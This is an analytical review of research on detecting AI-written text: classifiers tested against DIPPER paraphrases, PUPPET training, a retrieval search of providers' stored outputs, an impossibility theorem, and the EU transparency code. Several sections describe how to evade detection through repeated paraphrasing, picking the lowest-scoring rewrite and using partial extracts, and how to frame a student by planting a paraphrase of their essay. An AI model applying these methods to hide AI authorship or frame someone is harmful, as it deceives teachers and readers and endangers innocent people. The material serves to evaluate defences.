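If DIPPER leaves a signature, a classifier should be able to learn it. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, using BBC news articles and versions of them by GPT-4o. Their classifier labels each text as human-written, lightly edited by AI, reorganised by AI, or fully AI-generated. Its accuracy was 98% on ordinary text, but fell to 77% when the researchers added DIPPER paraphrases (at 60L, 60O) of the AI-involved texts to the test set.

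That figure includes the unparaphrased texts, which the classifier still handled well. If the researchers added one paraphrase for each AI-involved text, the classifier sorted only about half of the paraphrases correctly. Adding DIPPER's output to the training data raised overall accuracy to 95%, which implies about 90% on the paraphrases. It also raised accuracy from 62% to 87% on text reworded by GPT-5.1, a paraphraser the classifier had not been trained on.

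These numbers aren't comparable with detection rates, since mistaking light AI editing for heavy editing also counts as an error. In the training data, Zhao and colleagues paraphrased only the texts with some AI involvement, so the classifier could learn to treat DIPPER's style as proof that AI was involved from the start. It could then misjudge articles that people wrote themselves and reworded with DIPPER.

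An AI company could instead train its model to write text that its own detector can easily recognise. *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* introduces a method for doing this, called PUPPET. The model writes five responses to each prompt, and software scores each response on how machine-like it is according to a detector and how well it does the task. The model then trains to prefer the response with the best combined score over the one with the worst. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and a classifier that OpenAI released in 2019 to detect GPT-2's text, not the one it withdrew in 2023.

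DIPPER at 60L, 60O lowered the PUPPET-trained model's AUROC by only 1.2 percentage points, averaged over question answering, news summaries and essays. The watermarks in the same comparison lost up to 49.2 points. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned features of structure and style that paraphrasing can't easily remove, but they did not test this.

DIPPER's own signature probably accounts for part of the result, because ordinary text also became easier to detect after paraphrasing. AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.93 on essays by the untrained Llama 3, and from 0.67 to 0.90 on essays by Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. With PUPPET, Llama 3's essays scored 0.99 before paraphrasing and 0.96 afterwards, so their advantage over the untrained model's essays shrank from 0.12 to 0.03.

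The choice of detector also matters. When the researchers trained Llama 3 to be detectable by MAGE instead, AUROC on its news summaries fell from 0.95 to 0.85 after DIPPER. They didn't paraphrase the human texts, and they reported only AUROC for the paraphrased AI texts, so it is hard to tell how PUPPET would perform in practice. Before paraphrasing, for example, the untrained Llama 3's essays had an AUROC of 0.87, but the detector caught only 10.5% of them at a 1% false positive rate.

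## Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that searches a provider's record of everything its model has written, rather than looking for signs of AI writing. DIPPER changes the wording but keeps most of the content, so the search should often still find the original.

### How the search works

The provider saves every output and uses an encoder to turn each one into a vector. Checking a text then takes three steps.

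1. The provider encodes the candidate text in the same way.
2. The software computes the cosine similarity between the candidate and every stored output, and keeps the highest value.
3. It flags the text if that value is above a threshold, T.

With y as the candidate's vector and yᵢ as the vector of the i-th stored output, the score is

score = maxᵢ (y · yᵢ) / (|y| |yᵢ|)

An exact copy of a stored output scores 1. Lowering the threshold T catches copies that have been reworded more heavily, but it also flags more human texts that resemble a stored output. The provider has to find a suitable threshold by testing human writing, because retrieval has no formula linking the threshold to the false positive rate, as the green-token watermark does.

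The researchers tried two measures of similarity. The steps above describe the search with P-SP, the model they also used to check whether DIPPER preserves meaning. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks the stored outputs by the words they share with the candidate, giving rare words more weight. The software then scores the top-ranked output by its F1 word overlap with the candidate, which is also the measure that defines DIPPER's L setting.

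Suppose a stored answer has 200 words, and a 200-word paraphrase shares 90 of them. The F1 score is 2 × 90 / (200 + 200), or 0.45. A person's own 200-word answer to the same question might share 60 words, for a score of 0.30. With any threshold between those scores, the search would flag the paraphrase but not the person's answer.

### Why word overlap usually won

The table shows detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for text that DIPPER rewrote at 60L, 60O. The first figure in each cell is for a store of 3,000 outputs from the same model, and the second is for a store of 9,000 outputs from all three models.

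| Source model | Answers, P-SP | Answers, BM25 | Wikipedia, P-SP | Wikipedia, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.7% → 75.4% | 97.8% → 95.2% | 81.5% → 63.2% | 98.0% → 78.7% |
| OPT-13B | 85.3% → 76.4% | 97.3% → 94.4% | 77.7% → 65.6% | 95.3% → 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.1% → 84.6% | 96.2% → 96.0% | 49.5% → 45.6% | 37.4% → 37.4% |

On question answering with the smaller store, BM25 detected 96% to 98% of paraphrased answers, while the watermark detected 51% to 56% at the same setting.

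BM25 probably did better than P-SP because the human texts used to set the threshold answered the same questions as the AI texts. A person's answer has much of the same content as the stored one, so P-SP gives it a high score too, and the threshold has to rise. BM25 measures word overlap, which separates paraphrases from human answers better because names and technical terms often survive a paraphrase, while someone writing independently will choose many different words.

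Results from the pooled store support this explanation. The store holds three AI answers to every question, so a human answer is more likely to resemble one of them. For GPT2-XL's answers, the detection rate fell by 12 percentage points with P-SP and by fewer than 3 with BM25. When the researchers instead added 43,000 chatbot responses from ShareGPT, a collection of shared conversations, BM25 still caught 97.5%.

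The best version of the defence, BM25, relies mostly on the words DIPPER leaves unchanged, although the paper presents the defence as a search for meaning. At 60L, a paraphrase should have a word overlap of about 0.4 with its original. The tests go no higher than 60L, and BM25 could do much worse at 80L or 100L.

The retrieval defence did badly on GPT-3.5's Wikipedia continuations, catching only 37.4% of the strongest paraphrases with BM25 and 49.5% with P-SP. OpenAI's classifier caught just 15.6%, but the retrieval result is still a serious weakness because GPT-3.5 was the most capable of the three models.

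The paper doesn't explain this result, but GPT-3.5 may have been trained on these Wikipedia articles and repeated parts of them. The real articles would then match its stored outputs and raise the threshold. Pooling the outputs cut BM25's detection of GPT2-XL's Wikipedia text by 19 points, which fits this explanation. The question-answering test avoided the problem by using questions that people posted after the models' training data ended. DIPPER also seems to have changed GPT-3.5's text more, since 88.4% of the GPT-3.5 paraphrases passed the P-SP test for preserved meaning, compared with 94.3% for GPT2-XL.

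### Larger stores and shorter texts

A real provider would have far more than 9,000 outputs, so Krishna and colleagues built two larger stores of text generated by a T5 model, one imitating Project Gutenberg books and the other imitating Wikipedia. As each store grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, BM25's detection rate on paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for the books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia.

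The detection rate for Wikipedia text could fall further at a provider's full scale. If it kept falling by 9.6 points with every fifteenfold increase in stored texts, it would be about 63% for a store of 2 billion, while the rate for books would still be about 95%. This is a rough extrapolation from two data points. Testing it would be expensive for outsiders, since the paper estimates that generating a billion ChatGPT responses would cost $1 million.

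The researchers expect the losses to stay small, because long texts on the same topic soon diverge. They also suggest letting the user limit the search by date. A teacher could search only the outputs from the weeks when students were working on an essay, which would remove most chance matches.

Paraphrases of short texts are harder to find. In a store of 2 million outputs, BM25 found fewer than 25% of paraphrases when the query was 20 tokens long. This share rose quickly with query length and began to level off at around 50 tokens.

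Using only part of a response also weakens the search. In preliminary tests on the book data, BM25 detected 98.2% of full paraphrases, but only 68.8% and 72.6% in two tests on half of a paraphrase, and 56.1% when the text mixed two paraphrased responses. Without paraphrasing, it detected 86.2% of half-length extracts and 94.7% of texts made from halves of two responses.

The scoring method probably contributes to this, since F1 is lower when the two texts differ in length. If someone copies 100 words from a 200-word response, every copied word matches, but the score is 2 × 100 / (100 + 200), or 0.67. A student who takes two paragraphs from a long answer and adds some of their own would therefore be harder to catch than the main results suggest.

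### Storage and computing costs

In 2023, Krishna and colleagues estimated how much space OpenAI would need to store ChatGPT's outputs. ChatGPT had about 2 billion visits a month. At 500 tokens per visit, that makes 1 trillion tokens a month, or about 5 terabytes at 5 bytes per token. A few ordinary hard drives would hold that much text, though a search index would need more space.

One search of 15 million entries took about a second on a 14-core processor, comparable to a good laptop's. A store of 2 billion entries is 133 times larger, so a search would take a little over two minutes, or about a second if 130 such machines shared the work. A full year of outputs would take up 60 terabytes and need about 27 minutes to search on one machine, which is another reason to limit searches by date.

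These costs are small for a company that already runs a large language model. OpenAI was already keeping ChatGPT conversations for at least 30 days to monitor for abuse, even when users opted out of longer storage. Thirty days is long enough to check an essay handed in a week after it was generated, but too short for a fake news article that appears a year later.

### Privacy and other limits

A provider can search only its own outputs. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote a text would have to check with every provider, and the search can't cover text from open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Watermarks have much the same limitation.

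Memorised text can cause false accusations. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address, the store will contain it, and the search will then flag Lincoln's own words as AI-generated. The paper suggests searching the training data as well, since a passage that appears in both places is probably memorised.

Privacy is a harder problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and some of this reappears in the answers. Anyone allowed to search could submit guesses about a person and learn from a match that the provider has stored something similar. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, capping the number of searches and returning only a yes or no.

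Retrieval relies on stored outputs, but European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a student could use it to remove evidence of cheating. The researchers argue that detecting AI text is a good enough reason to override such requests temporarily, citing the law's exceptions for free expression and legal claims. That argument seems weak for routine homework checks, because the provider would have to keep millions of people's conversations in case some of them had cheated.

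### The impossibility argument

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argue that detection becomes harder as AI writing grows more like human writing. They measure the difference between the two with total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if AI and human writing have identical distributions, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

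The texts a detector flags are one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates, and capping the detection rate at 100%, gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches at most 21% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that TV was smaller for larger versions of GPT-2, though they say it is extremely difficult to measure precisely.

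The theorem covers detectors that judge a text by its content alone, but a search also uses a record of what the model has written. If a model wrote exactly like a person (TV = 0), nothing in a 300-word essay could reveal its origin. But if the same 300 words were in the provider's store, it would be very unlikely that someone had written them independently.

The impossibility theorem still holds, so Krishna and colleagues overstate their case when they write that their defence "directly contradicts" it. Once the provider has stored its outputs, the AI texts to be detected form a fixed list, and human writing almost never matches a long entry on it. The total variation distance between that list and human writing is therefore close to 1, and the theorem's bound allows nearly perfect detection. Paraphrasing makes the bound restrictive again, because each stored text has many possible rewrites,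 and the loosest of them will resemble what other people might write on the subject.

### Repeated paraphrasing

Sadasivan and colleagues tested how far paraphrasing could go. They took 1,000 passages that a small OPT model had written from the openings of news articles, and ran each through DIPPER up to five times, feeding each rewrite back in. The search caught almost all of the passages after one round but fewer than about 60% after five. An attacker who could query the detector could also choose whichever of the five versions scored lowest, which reduced detection to about 50%. (A 2023 survey cites a 75% drop, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.)

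Krishna and colleagues had dismissed this attack because they expected the meaning to drift too far. The human ratings that Sadasivan and colleagues collected give that expectation some support. Three workers compared each of 20 passages with its paraphrases, on the same 1-to-5 scale as in the DIPPER study. After one round, 70% of the ratings were 4 or 5, and none were merely "topically related". After five rounds, 61% were 4 or 5, and 17.5% were "topically related". The trend is uneven, as one might expect from such a small sample, with 80% of the ratings at 4 or 5 after four rounds.

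Sadasivan and colleagues describe the loss of quality as slight and also cite a reading test, in which a language model judged whether each of 200 paraphrased passages still supported the right answer to a question. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 95.5% after five rounds of paraphrasing. But the test was lenient, because the prompt included the right answer and one question can check only a small part of a 300-token passage.

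A search is most likely to miss the paraphrases that drift furthest from the original, so some of the successful evasions are probably poor paraphrases. The ratings can't be used to estimate how many, because they are for different passages, written by a larger model. Repeated paraphrasing still threatens the defence, especially for spam or social media posts, where an attacker may not care about keeping every detail.

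### Planting human text in the store

The store also creates a new way to frame someone. A malicious teacher could paste a student's essay into a chatbot and ask for a paraphrase. The provider would save the result, and a later search would match it to the student's original. Sadasivan and colleagues found that this worked every time.

Dates could help the student, because a matching output created after the essay was handed in doesn't show who wrote the essay. But a service that returns only a yes or no, as Krishna and colleagues recommend for privacy, would hide the date from the student. Dates also wouldn't help someone who had asked a chatbot to proofread their own essay before submitting it, since the corrected copy would already be in the store.

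### The European code of practice

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) dates the final version to 10 June 2026.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, makes watermarks the main method for plain text. Signatories must watermark any text longer than 200 tokens. The code lists paraphrasing among the ordinary changes that detection should withstand, as far as technically feasible. Because text watermarks are less reliable, companies may limit detector access to verified experts, including schools and researchers.

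Under the final version of the code, signatories "may" use logging or fingerprinting, but can't rely on them alone. Logging means keeping a searchable verbatim record of outputs, while fingerprinting reduces content to short descriptors that can survive alterations. The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) had required one of the two "where necessary" to make up for weaknesses in the other marks.

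Companies that do keep logs must meet conditions that would weaken the search as a defence against cheating. Users must be able to control what the company logs and how long it keeps the data, so a student could presumably opt out. The logs must also contain only outputs. Krishna and colleagues had suggested storing prompts too, because an attacker could otherwise generate an essay in pieces too short to match.

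By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Anthropic chose a version of SynthID for Claude's text, Information Age reported. Anthropic says heavy rewriting can make the watermark undetectable, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). OpenAI already has a public checker for images and has told users that it plans to extend its marking to text.

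No provider seems to have announced a search of its stored text. A more limited version may appear in schools first. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the Commission, Puccetti (2026) expects schools to make more use of self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can read. Checking those logs would avoid searching everyone's conversations, but students could still use a different chatbot at home.
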